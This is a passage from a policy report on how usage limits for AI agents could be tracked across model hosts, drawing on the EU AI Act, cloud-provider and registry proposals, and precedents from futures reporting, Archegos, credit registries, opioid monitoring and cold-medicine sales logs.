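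The centre could use the same kind of hardware to remove duplicates. Hosts would send encrypted lists of call numbers and token counts to a protected program, which would count each call once and release only the total. Everyone involved would have to trust the processor's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in such protections. Both companies would still have to record the same number for each call.

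A protected meter counts only the calls that pass through it. A host could run the same model on another machine without a meter, and an operator could run an open-weight model on its own. For agents outside the reach of any deployer, Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers look for and investigate unusually large uses of computing. This might reveal a large group of agents, but it wouldn't show how many tokens any one agent had used.

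## Legal duties and proposals for sharing usage data

Every method for linking usage records depends on companies taking part. A host has to store an agent's identifier or report how many tokens the agent used, but it gains little from doing either once it has been paid. A law could require companies to take part. The European Union's AI Act contains several duties to keep records and pass on information, but its logging duties don't start until December 2027, apply only to some agents and don't mention token counts.

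### Agents that the EU's logging duties cover

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to **high-risk** systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, or if it is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

The boundaries of the high-risk category are uncertain. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 AI uses in which nearly 40% could not be clearly classified. They also describe the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its maker excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer isn't enough if the maker's other materials suggest such uses are feasible.

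The travel app is probably not high-risk. Suppose instead that a software firm sells universities an agent that sorts admission applications. The agent runs on a developer's model, which a cloud provider hosts. The Act calls the software firm the "provider" because it sells the system under its own name. The term "system provider" avoids confusion with the cloud provider. The university is the "deployer" because it uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses an agent only for private purposes isn't a deployer.

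### Logs that companies must keep

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an annotated copy of the text, the logs must help people identify risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who checked the result. The software firm could leave token counts out of the admissions agent's logs if it decided they weren't relevant to any of the article's purposes.

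Article 19 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the software firm to keep its logs for at least six months. *Article 26* (on the EU's AI Act Service Desk) sets the same minimum for the university. Each duty covers only logs under the organization's own control.

This condition leaves gaps. If the agent runs entirely on the software firm's systems, the university may control no logs. The developer and the cloud provider are neither the system provider nor the deployer of the admissions agent, so these two articles don't require them to keep any logs. OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete the text of API calls within 30 days, so an authority that opened an inquiry in the fourth month might have only the host's token counts to compare with the software firm's log.

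According to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, the system provider must give authorities access to the logs when they investigate, and must tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

Deployers have to report some events without waiting for a request. If the university has reason to think that the agent presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must tell the software firm and the authority, and stop using the agent. It must also report serious incidents immediately, first to the firm and then to the authorities. Exceeding a token limit wouldn't trigger either duty unless it also created such a risk or caused a serious incident.

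Article 72 requires the system provider to monitor its product after sale. Under the original 2024 wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and deployers may supply some of these data. The 2026 amendments changed parts of the article. Performance differs from consumption, since an agent can sort applications accurately while using twice the tokens its operator promised.

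None of these duties applies yet. Article 12 applies from December 2, 2027 for the eight listed areas and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products, the same dates that Gardhouse and colleagues give for the high-risk duties in general. The EU postponed the duties in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to its preamble, the technical standards and the national arrangements for supervising and certifying systems were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

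| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | System provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | Nobody, until someone inspects the logs |
| 19 | System provider | Keep logs under its control for at least six months | Authorities, during an inquiry |
| 25 | Earlier provider; suppliers of models and tools | Give information, technical access and other help | System provider |
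| 26 | Deployer | Monitor use, keep logs under its control for at least six months, report risks and serious incidents | System provider and authorities |
| 72 | System provider | Collect and analyse performance data after sale | System provider itself |

### Information that suppliers owe each other

Only Article 25 deals mainly with information that passes between companies. It covers two situations.

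In one, a customer turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Suppose the university buys a general office agent and sets it up to sort applications. The university then becomes the system's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the agent's original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system.

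In the other situation, which is more common for agents, a system provider buys parts from other companies. The provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended article explicitly includes suppliers of AI models. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported in April 2026 that negotiators provisionally wanted to extend the duties to developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt.

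The article doesn't mention usage data. The software firm could argue that it needs the host's token counts to keep proper logs, but the host could reply that Article 12 doesn't require them. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary contract terms for some of these agreements. A standard clause requiring hosts to report each agent's token count would be a modest way to get the data without a new law, although companies could refuse to use it.

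Such agreements work poorly for outside tools. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the companies behind an agent's tools often fall outside the Act's main categories, and doubt that contracts alone will produce the cooperation needed for oversight. An agent may also use a public website whose owner has signed no agreement with the operator.

### A duty to oversee without the information to do it

Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar mismatch in the Act's rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires system providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice faults, interpret their output and stop them. This takes detailed knowledge of how the underlying model behaves. Developers of general-purpose models must give system providers enough information to comply with the Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the required disclosures aren't detailed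 enough for hands-on oversight, and conclude that system providers will probably lack the information they need.

Deployers, by contrast, are closest to what the agent does, yet the Act doesn't clearly oblige them to carry out the oversight measures that the system provider designs. The university must assign competent people to supervise the admissions agent and be ready to suspend it. Gardhouse and colleagues interpret the rest of the university's monitoring duty as little more than passive observation.

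The missing information here concerns the model's behaviour. A system provider can usually see the token counts for its own calls. But a law on total limits could easily repeat the mistake by making the software firm answerable for an agent's total usage without giving the firm a right to other companies' counts. The firm would then have a duty it couldn't fulfil.

### Different regulators for the model and the agent

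The Act also divides the evidence among regulators. National market surveillance authorities oversee high-risk systems, while the AI Office oversees general-purpose models. When the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office oversees both. The admissions agent comes from two companies, so a national authority would supervise the software firm and the AI Office would supervise the model developer. An inquiry into the agent might need both regulators.

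According to Gardhouse and colleagues, national authorities can demand documentation and datasets, inspect business premises without notice and, under certain conditions, read source code. The AI Office has similar powers over developers of the most capable models. A system provider that suspects a developer of breaking the rules can complain to the AI Office.

Authorities can also have a system withdrawn from the market, which can include asking other companies to restrict access to the APIs people use to reach it. This is the closest the Act comes to a stop order across several companies. The power addresses breaches of the Act and risks, so a customer couldn't use it to enforce a token limit in a contract.

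Incident reports may not provide the missing usage data either. A company has to report a serious incident only once it can establish a causal link to its system or model. With an agent, the evidence for that link may be spread across the model, the tools and the operator's settings. System providers must investigate, but no specific rule requires them to report what they find.

### State laws in California and New York

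California and New York have passed laws on the developers of the most capable models. Gardhouse and colleagues note that these laws apply based on who the developer is, not on a system's intended use. This avoids having to decide whether an admissions agent or an office agent is high-risk, but it leaves out smaller companies that develop or run capable agents.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both require large developers to publish safety policies and report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither requires a developer to share usage data with a rival host, a cloud provider or an operator, so neither would help an auditor add up one agent's tokens. Another state's law could still include such a duty.

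### Cloud providers as record keepers

Some proposals for wider sharing predate these laws. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed giving cloud providers a formal role in regulation. Providers would secure their machines, keep records on their customers, verify certain facts about customers' activities and sometimes cut off customers that break the rules. The paper compares providers to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and to banks, which keep records to help prevent money laundering.

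The records would show who the customer is, how much computing it used and whether it was training a model or running one. Cloud providers could work this out from billing information and basic technical data about their machines, without reading the customer's code or data. Finer details, such as which data a customer used for training, would require access to that code or data, or further research on protected hardware.

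The scheme would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. At 2 euros per million tokens, the research agent's 115 million tokens cost 230 euros. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, although they say the same measures could help governments that wanted to regulate those too. The scheme might therefore reveal a company running a huge number of agents on rented machines, but it would miss a single agent that exceeds its limit by 15 million tokens.

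The paper's main example was US Executive Order 14110, which called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend these duties to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Governments that link figures from hosts and operators

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments collect and link information from several sources, because they test some models before release but know little about how people use them afterwards. Hosts would report how much their models run, broken down by industry and region. Operators would report what people use their applications for and how much those applications use outside tools. Governments would then compare both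 sets of data with reports of incidents and wider effects.

Suppose hosts report heavy use by recruitment companies, and operators report that most of this use is screening CVs with the same few systems. A regulator with both sets of figures would know that a bias in one system could affect applicants to many employers, which neither set would show alone.

A government could begin by asking companies for usage data. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives combined figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues describe voluntary requests as lighter and more flexible. However, these requests depend on companies' goodwill, and the companies that agree may not be typical. Legal demands cover more companies but work well only if the government knows what to ask for.

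Totals for an industry or a region can't show whether one agent stayed within its limit. A government might learn that travel companies used 10 trillion tokens last year without knowing anything about the woman's flight to Lisbon. Adding the operators' volumes to the hosts' would also count many tokens twice. The paper supports agent identifiers and activity logs, which could provide the missing detail, but its main list of suggested data consists of broad statistics.

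Adoption has been partial. Stein and colleagues cite the AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale and on serious incidents as existing examples of compulsory reporting, but these rules will now apply to high-risk systems later than planned. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, 24 developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused. The code's possible safeguards for agents include tools for monitoring incidents and ways of identifying AI systems, but it doesn't require developers to adopt them.

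### Shared rules among the participating organisations

Organisations that run agents in a shared environment, such as an online marketplace, can also agree on common rules, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues call federated governance. The marketplace could require each operator to report its agents' token use every day, and could suspend an agent that came close to its limit. Each operator would give up some control over its own agents in exchange for information about other operators' agents.

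Reid and colleagues warn that members' conflicting incentives cause new kinds of failure in such arrangements. Their report describes who could act on each risk but doesn't recommend policies. It also leaves out cases where people break the rules they agreed to. This is a large omission for usage limits, because an operator that has exceeded its limit has an obvious reason to underreport its usage.

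The rules also bind only the group's members, so the scheme would miss an agent's tokens at any host that hadn't joined. For agents on the open internet, Reid and colleagues find no central authority that could set common rules. Any governance that exists there comes from many separate bodies.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These categories don't include routine token counts, but the exchange could warn one host about a method of attack that another had seen.

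### A usage registry

A **usage registry** would collect records from several hosts and add them up for each agent or operator. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest a similar idea, in which the AI Office or another central body would pool information that companies already provide under the AI Act. They call this a useful starting point because no single company can see how many agents interact.

But the information already collected under the Act wouldn't produce a total. Developers notify the AI Office when a model in training is about to become powerful enough for the strictest rules. Those that follow the code of practice also submit their safety policies and a report on each new model. Most of this information describes a model before anyone outside the company uses it, and even the later incident reports don't include the number of tokens an agent uses.

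For a registry to work, hosts would therefore have to be under a new duty to report each time an agent used another fixed number of tokens. The registry could order hosts to stop an agent at its limit only if the law or the parties' contracts allowed it.

A registry of AI agents could be voluntary or compulsory. Under a voluntary scheme, an operator that wanted to reassure a customer would register its agent and authorise its hosts to report its usage. This would be fairly easy to start because participating operators would benefit. But the registry would cover only the accounts that the operator declared, so it could not prove that the operator had no others. Finding undeclared accounts would require a compulsory scheme, in which every host reported every agent and checked which operator controlled each account.

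The registry would need few people to add up token counts, but it would need experts to investigate suspicious ones. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and the independent experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 in its safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

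The table compares the four arrangements.

| Who holds the data | Data sent | Trigger | Reader | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers (Heim and colleagues) | Customer's identity; amount and type of computing | Very large workloads | Cloud provider; government where the law requires a report | Cloud provider can restrict or cut off computing |
| Governments (Stein and colleagues) | Usage by industry, region and purpose; incidents | Voluntary request or legal demand | Government agencies and safety institutes | Whatever powers existing regulators have |
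| Participating organisations (Reid and colleagues) | Whatever their shared rules require | The shared rules | Members, or a body they appoint | Only what members have accepted, such as suspending an agent |
| Usage registry | Tokens for each agent at each host | Each set amount of usage | Registry; an auditor or customer might see only the result | Stop order, if law or contracts allow it |

Only the registry is meant to add up one agent's usage across hosts. It would also require the most from companies, so the usual objections to sharing data apply most strongly to it.

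### Privacy

Records that make an agent accountable can also expose the people who use it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed this problem in March 2026. It gives the example of a medical agent. Investigators need to trace the agent's errors, but a full record of its work may contain intimate facts about patients. People with access to the record could later use it for other purposes.

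Jenkins and colleagues propose storing records in layers, so that an investigator sees only the layer needed for the task. Companies could also delete routine data sooner than evidence of an incident. The paper sensibly suggests judging any such design by whether each party can answer the questions it has a right to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

A registry for total limits could do fairly well on this test. It needs only an identifier and some numbers, and it can answer yes or no when a customer asks whether an agent stayed below 100 million tokens. But usage figures can also reveal confidential information. If a law firm's usage tripled in the week before two of its clients merged, anyone with daily figures might guess at the merger. Monthly figures would reveal less, but they would arrive too late to stop an agent at its limit.

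Privacy is a stronger objection to investigations after an incident, which need the text as well as the counts.

### Commercial secrecy and competition law

Hosts don't want rivals to learn how much they sell and to whom. Stein and colleagues accept that figures on AI use may reveal commercial openings, but say that publishing some of these figures could encourage useful competition. They also warn against promising companies complete confidentiality, because in other industries this has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

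The law can also limit what companies share. The AI Act protects trade secrets when an earlier provider must help a new one. Competition law in the EU and the United States can forbid rivals from exchanging sensitive information, such as recent sales to named customers, because doing so could help them coordinate prices. An agreement among hosts to share their token counts with each other would therefore be legally risky.

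A neutral registry would reduce the risk, since each host would send its figures to the registry and see nobody else's. Cryptographic masks could hide each host's figures even from the registry. But a host that receives a stop order and knows the agent's limit can still subtract its own sales from that limit to estimate what its rivals sold. A legal duty to report to a public body would probably be easier to defend than a private agreement among rivals, but lawyers would still have to consider what each host could infer.

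Reporting costs can also affect competition. Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect because it covers only the largest cloud providers and customers. That reasoning doesn't apply to a registry that includes every small host. Exempting small sales would lower the cost but let operators avoid reporting by splitting their usage among hosts. If a host didn't have to report an agent that used less than 5 million tokens a month, an operator could spread nearly 100 million tokens a month over 20 hosts without triggering a report.

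### Concentration of power

Many large cloud providers train models themselves or have close ties to a developer, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic, so they are not neutral record keepers. Heim and colleagues note that US and British competition authorities were already examining such relationships in 2024. A cloud provider with a legal role in enforcement would hold records on its competitors and might have to decide whether to cut one of them off.

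Moving the records to a government body or a registry would remove that conflict of interest but create another powerful institution. A registry able to stop an agent at every host could mistakenly put the agent's operator out of business. The companies it oversees might also influence its rules. Gardhouse and colleagues report concerns that several American developers had privileged access late in the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

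Dividing the work would limit these dangers. Hosts could count the tokens an agent uses, the registry could add up their counts, and a regulator or court could decide whether to stop the agent and hear appeals. This would cause delay, however. An agent that uses 10 million tokens an hour would reach a limit of 100 million in ten hours, before most courts could respond. One compromise would be an automatic pause at the limit, which the operator could challenge quickly. A pause is less harmful than a ban, although it could still interrupt urgent work.

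### Self-hosting and moving abroad

Operators that dislike reporting could run open-weight models themselves. Stein and colleagues see little difficulty as long as these models run on a cloud provider's machines, because some company still receives the usage data. If thousands of people and small firms run them on their own hardware, it becomes hard to collect that data at scale.

The AI Act doesn't let operators of high-risk systems avoid logging by running everything themselves. Such an operator controls all the logs, so it may have to keep more of them than one that uses an outside host, but nobody else would have a record to compare with them. Heim and colleagues want their rules to cover the computing that an AI company supplies to itself, so that the company can't escape them by claiming to have no customers. Their size threshold would still exempt a small operator with a few machines.

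Operators could also move their work to a country with weaker rules. For this reason, Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. The AI Act covers providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This helps with foreign companies that sell to Europeans, but it doesn't give a registry any figures from a host that sells only outside the EU.

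A compulsory registry could even make the usage figures less accurate if operators responded by moving work to models on their own machines. A customer could forbid self-hosted models in the contract but would still have to rely on the operator to say which machines it used.

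## Results of pooled records in credit, securities and medicine sales

A usage registry for AI agents is still a proposal, but other industries have long pooled records on customers who deal with several suppliers, with mixed results. In the United States, shared prescription records reduced the number of patients who collected opioids from many doctors, but only in states that made doctors consult the records. A shared log of cold-medicine sales blocked hundreds of thousands of purchases, yet illegal drug laboratories multiplied in the states that had used such tracking longest. When Brazil's credit registry began to cover more firms, the risky ones borrowed more.

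### Futures traders who use several brokers

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a fixed price on a later date. US rules limit how many contracts a speculator may hold, partly because someone who controls much of a market can manipulate its price. Chan and colleagues' example of combined accounts comes from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this market.

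Each clearing member, a firm that settles trades with the exchange's clearing house, also reports its customers' combined position to the CFTC. The CFTC explains that this figure could belong to one large trader or to many small ones, and wouldn't reveal a trader who held large positions through two members. The large-trader reports fill this gap in four steps.

1. At the end of each trading day, every broker checks whether a customer's position in any one expiry month has reached a set reporting level.
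2. If it has, the broker reports the customer's whole position in that commodity, including months in which the position is small.
3. The CFTC adds up each owner's positions across accounts and brokers. Under the rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, accounts that the same people control count as one.
4. The CFTC compares the total with the limit.

Suppose the reporting level is 200 contracts and the limit is 1,000. A trader holds 600 contracts with one broker and 700 with another, all for the same month. Neither broker sees a breach, but both file reports, and the CFTC finds that she holds 1,300 in total. If she instead held 130 contracts with each of ten brokers, no account would reach the reporting level, and the CFTC would not learn of her position from these reports.

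Even an established system like this is slow to change. The CFTC's *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024) replaced a format that limited each record to 80 characters. According to *Position Reporting Under CFTC Part 17*, a guide from the exchange operator CME Group, brokers had two years to switch, and a January 2026 letter set conditions for further relief from enforcement. AI hosts would have to agree on a format from scratch.

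The reports show that a regulator can compile a daily total of one customer's dealings with competing firms. It is harder to tell how much the reports reduce traders' positions, because they cover all large futures traders in the United States, so there are no exempt large traders there for comparison.

### Archegos and the banks that financed it

Large-trader reports cover futures and options, but Archegos Capital Management, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, traded shares and swaps. In its swaps, a bank paid Archegos any gain on a share, and Archegos paid the bank any loss. Archegos traded through several prime brokers, the bank departments that lend to large investors. Each required a deposit, called margin, to cover possible losses.

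In March 2021, several of Archegos's main holdings fell sharply and it could no longer pay what it owed. On the evening of March 25, it told its brokers on a joint call that it held positions worth $120 billion and had $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. Credit Suisse had financed about $21 billion of these positions that month, roughly a sixth of the total, and lost about $5.5 billion. Hetzner (2021) put the banks' combined losses at $10 billion.

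Other banks' positions mattered to Credit Suisse because margin protects a bank only if it can sell the client's shares at a good price. When several banks hold the same shares for one client, they may all have to sell at once, which pushes the price down. In February 2021, a Credit Suisse analyst raised the concern that Archegos might hold the same shares at other banks and that higher margins there might force it to sell.

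But missing information explains only part of the loss. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), by a special committee of the bank's board, found that the client had broken the bank's limits for about a year. One limit capped the potential loss from an Archegos default at $20 million, but by August 2020 the estimate was nearly $530 million. In a separate stress test, Archegos exceeded the $250 million limit more than threefold. The bank switched to a milder test, which Archegos also failed.

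In February 2021, the bank's risk staff suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion in margin. The business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and settled for $500 million. Between March 11 and March 19, it paid $2.4 billion of surplus margin back to Archegos.

The committee thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about the size of its positions. It also found that risk staff knew of large holdings in the same shares at other banks but didn't insist on details. A shared record would have revealed the $120 billion sooner, and a figure that large might have been harder to ignore. But the bank didn't enforce its own limits, so it might not have acted on the total either.

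### Lenders that share borrowers' records

Credit registries and private credit bureaus show a lender what an applicant owes and whether she has paid on time. Doblas-Madrid and Minetti (2013), in *Sharing information in the credit market*, studied contracts between lenders and firms recorded in a US credit bureau. Lenders joined at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had the shared records with those that did not. Firms were less likely to pay late or default after lenders joined, especially if lenders had known little about them before joining.

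Lenders joined at different times, which makes a general economic recovery a less likely explanation for the result. But they chose when to join, so other changes in their business could have contributed.

Fewer defaults don't necessarily mean smaller debts. In *Information Sharing, Access to Finance, Loan Contract Design, and the Labor Market*, Beck, Behr and de Freitas Oliveira studied a reduction in the reporting threshold of Brazil's public credit registry. The lower threshold added firms whose loans had previously been too small to appear.

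Risky firms borrowed more after their records became visible, mainly from banks they hadn't used before. Safer firms paid lower interest, mainly on loans from their existing banks. Defaults by risky firms fell at their existing banks but rose at the new ones. The new loans didn't harm the existing banks, although the theory of non-exclusive contracts predicts that a second loan harms the first lender. This may be because the existing banks also shortened the terms of their loans.

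The registry in Brazil helped banks find customers and, as might be expected, some customers borrowed more. A registry of AI usage could have a similar effect if it showed hosts each operator's total usage without limiting it. A host that learned how much an operator bought elsewhere might offer it a discount to win that business.

### Opioid records that doctors may or must consult

Some patients get opioids (strong painkillers) from several doctors who don't know about each other. By the end of 2013, every US state except Missouri had passed a law for a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database of patients' prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. A doctor or pharmacist who looks up a patient can see what others have supplied and refuse to supply more.

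Few doctors checked the pooled records voluntarily. A year after Florida's programme started, fewer than one in ten had even created a login. When New York made lookups compulsory in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

*The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2018) tested whether requiring doctors to check prescription records made a difference. It used a 5% random sample of people with prescription cover under Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, with about 950,000 people in each half-year from 2007 to 2013. In those years, 17 states introduced programmes that doctors could choose whether to use, and ten required doctors to check the records in at least some cases. Buchmueller and Carey compared changes in each group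 with changes in other states over the same period.

The programmes that doctors could ignore didn't reduce any measure of misuse. The table shows the results where lookups were compulsory.

| Measure in a half-year | Share of opioid users, all states | Change with compulsory lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more prescribers | 2.3% | Down 8% |
| Five or more pharmacies | 0.6% | Down 16% |
| Overlapping prescriptions for the same drug | 9% | Down 6% |
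| More than seven months' supply | 9% | Down 5% (weaker evidence) |
| Very high average daily dose | 1.7% | No change |
| Opioid poisoning | 0.2% | No clear change |

The 8% fall amounts to about two fewer patients per 1,000 opioid users. The effects were larger among people who had previously used five or more prescribers within six months. In that group, the share using five or more pharmacies fell by a quarter. Laws that required a lookup for every patient seemed to reduce quantities more than laws that applied only when a doctor was suspicious, though the differences weren't always statistically clear.

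Where lookups were compulsory, patients more often got around the records by going to doctors in other states, which kept separate databases, although the evidence for this is weaker. Pooling records can't help when one supplier provides everything. A third of the patients with more than seven months' supply had obtained it from a single prescriber, who could already have known the total.

Buchmueller and Carey suggest that poisonings did not fall, perhaps because patients replaced the missing prescriptions with drugs from other sources. Alternatively, the laws may mainly have reduced the amount that patients sold to others. They also cite a 2016 study by Dowell and colleagues that linked compulsory lookups to fewer overdose deaths in the general population, so the effect on health is still disputed.

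### A shared log that blocks sales of cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant and the main ingredient of illegally made methamphetamine. A US law passed in 2006 limits how much of it a person may buy per day and per month, and requires shops to log their sales. When shops kept separate logs, a buyer could reach the limit at one shop and buy more at another.

The National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx) links the logs of all participating states. It checks each buyer's earlier purchases and alerts the sales clerk to stop a sale that would exceed the limit. Of these systems, it is the closest to a total limit on an AI agent, because it applies one fixed limit across many sellers before each sale.

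The system blocked 435,406 purchases in 11 states in 2011, about one for every 36 purchases, according to *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Some were blocked for other reasons, such as the buyer's age.

But illegal production didn't fall. The table shows how many laboratories, dump sites and related materials police reported in the three states that had used electronic tracking longest.

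| State | Electronic tracking began | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 2,326 |

In a later review, the Tennessee Comptroller (2014) still described the number of incidents as high. These figures count incidents, not the quantity of drugs produced. Producers had begun making small batches in plastic bottles, which could raise the number of incidents even if total production stayed the same.

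GAO also blames "smurfing", in which a producer recruits many people who each buy the legal amount. Boxes that cost $7 or less in a shop resold for $30 to $100. Some buyers also used false identification. In Tennessee, a group of at least eight people used more than 70 false identities over nine months to buy 664 grams, and the system blocked only one of their purchases.

Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Mississippi's incidents fell by 66% from their peak to about 321 in 2011. In Oregon, GAO's statistical analysis linked the requirement to a fall of over 90% in the rate of incidents. But incidents also fell by 76% in California and 94% in Washington, neither of which required a prescription. Federal money for cleaning up laboratories also ran out for several months in 2011, which gave the police less reason to report them.

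The prescription requirement probably helped, but it was also a burden on people with ordinary colds. According to a later white paper for NASCSA, an association of state drug-control authorities, legislators in 27 states had introduced more than 100 bills for such a requirement since 2010. Oregon and Mississippi were still the only states with the requirement.

### Identity when an agent can be copied

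NPLEx enforced its limit on each identity, but a producer could obtain more identities through smurfing, which raised the price of a box at least fourfold. Copying an AI agent costs almost nothing until the copy starts working, so a separate limit for each agent would be much cheaper to evade.

Hosts could follow the futures rules and count all accounts under common control as one. They would then add up tokens for each operator, so copying an agent would gain nothing. To avoid this, the operator would have to create new companies or recruit other account holders, as smurfing groups do. To make that difficult, hosts would have to check who controls an account before its first call, but operators now expect to open accounts quickly.

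A customer still can't tell from an operator's total whether her own agent stayed within its limit, so a registry would need separate labels for agents as well as reliable identities for operators.

### Compulsory reporting and compulsory checking

Futures brokers must report their large customers, but no comparable duty gave Credit Suisse its rivals' figures on Archegos. Even compulsory reporting misses activity outside the area it covers, such as patients going to doctors in other states. Those patients had to travel, whereas an AI agent can send its next call to a host in another country within a second, or to an open-weight model on the operator's own machines. The gap left by self-supply is much wider for AI than for medicine, because few patients can make their own opioids.

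Checking the records is a separate duty, and the voluntary prescription programmes failed largely because doctors didn't do it. They complained that lookups interrupted their work and that prescription histories were hard to interpret. AI hosts have less excuse, because software can automatically compare a token count with a limit before every call. But a host that earns money from each call may prefer not to know the total, so the check would probably have to be compulsory, and it should cover all operators, not just suspicious ones.

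### Speed and the power to refuse

A lender can take days to consider an application, the CFTC receives its reports once a day, and Credit Suisse's risk committees worked with data that were four to six weeks old. All of these would be too slow for a busy AI agent, which at 10 million tokens an hour could use 240 million before a daily report arrived. AI hosts would need a system closer to NPLEx, which checks each purchase while the buyer waits.

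Someone must also be willing to refuse a customer. Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin or end the swaps, but it feared that Archegos would move to another bank. A model host that cuts off a large operator also risks sending that business to a competitor. A pharmacy using NPLEx has less reason to worry about losing the sale, because the system will block the same buyer at every other participating pharmacy. A stop order that bound all hosts at once would likewise give each host less reason to worry about losing business to the others.

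Automatic refusal can make investigations harder, though. Indiana and Tennessee had used systems that recorded purchases above the limit without blocking them, which gave police a list of offenders and grounds for a search warrant. After these states switched to NPLEx, officials found that identifying the people behind illegal production took longer, because buyers no longer exceeded the limit under their own names. An AI registry that stopped every agent at its limit could have the same problem. An operator that moved the remaining work to undeclared accounts would look like one that had obeyed, unless the registry also recorded refused calls and someone investigated what the operator did next.
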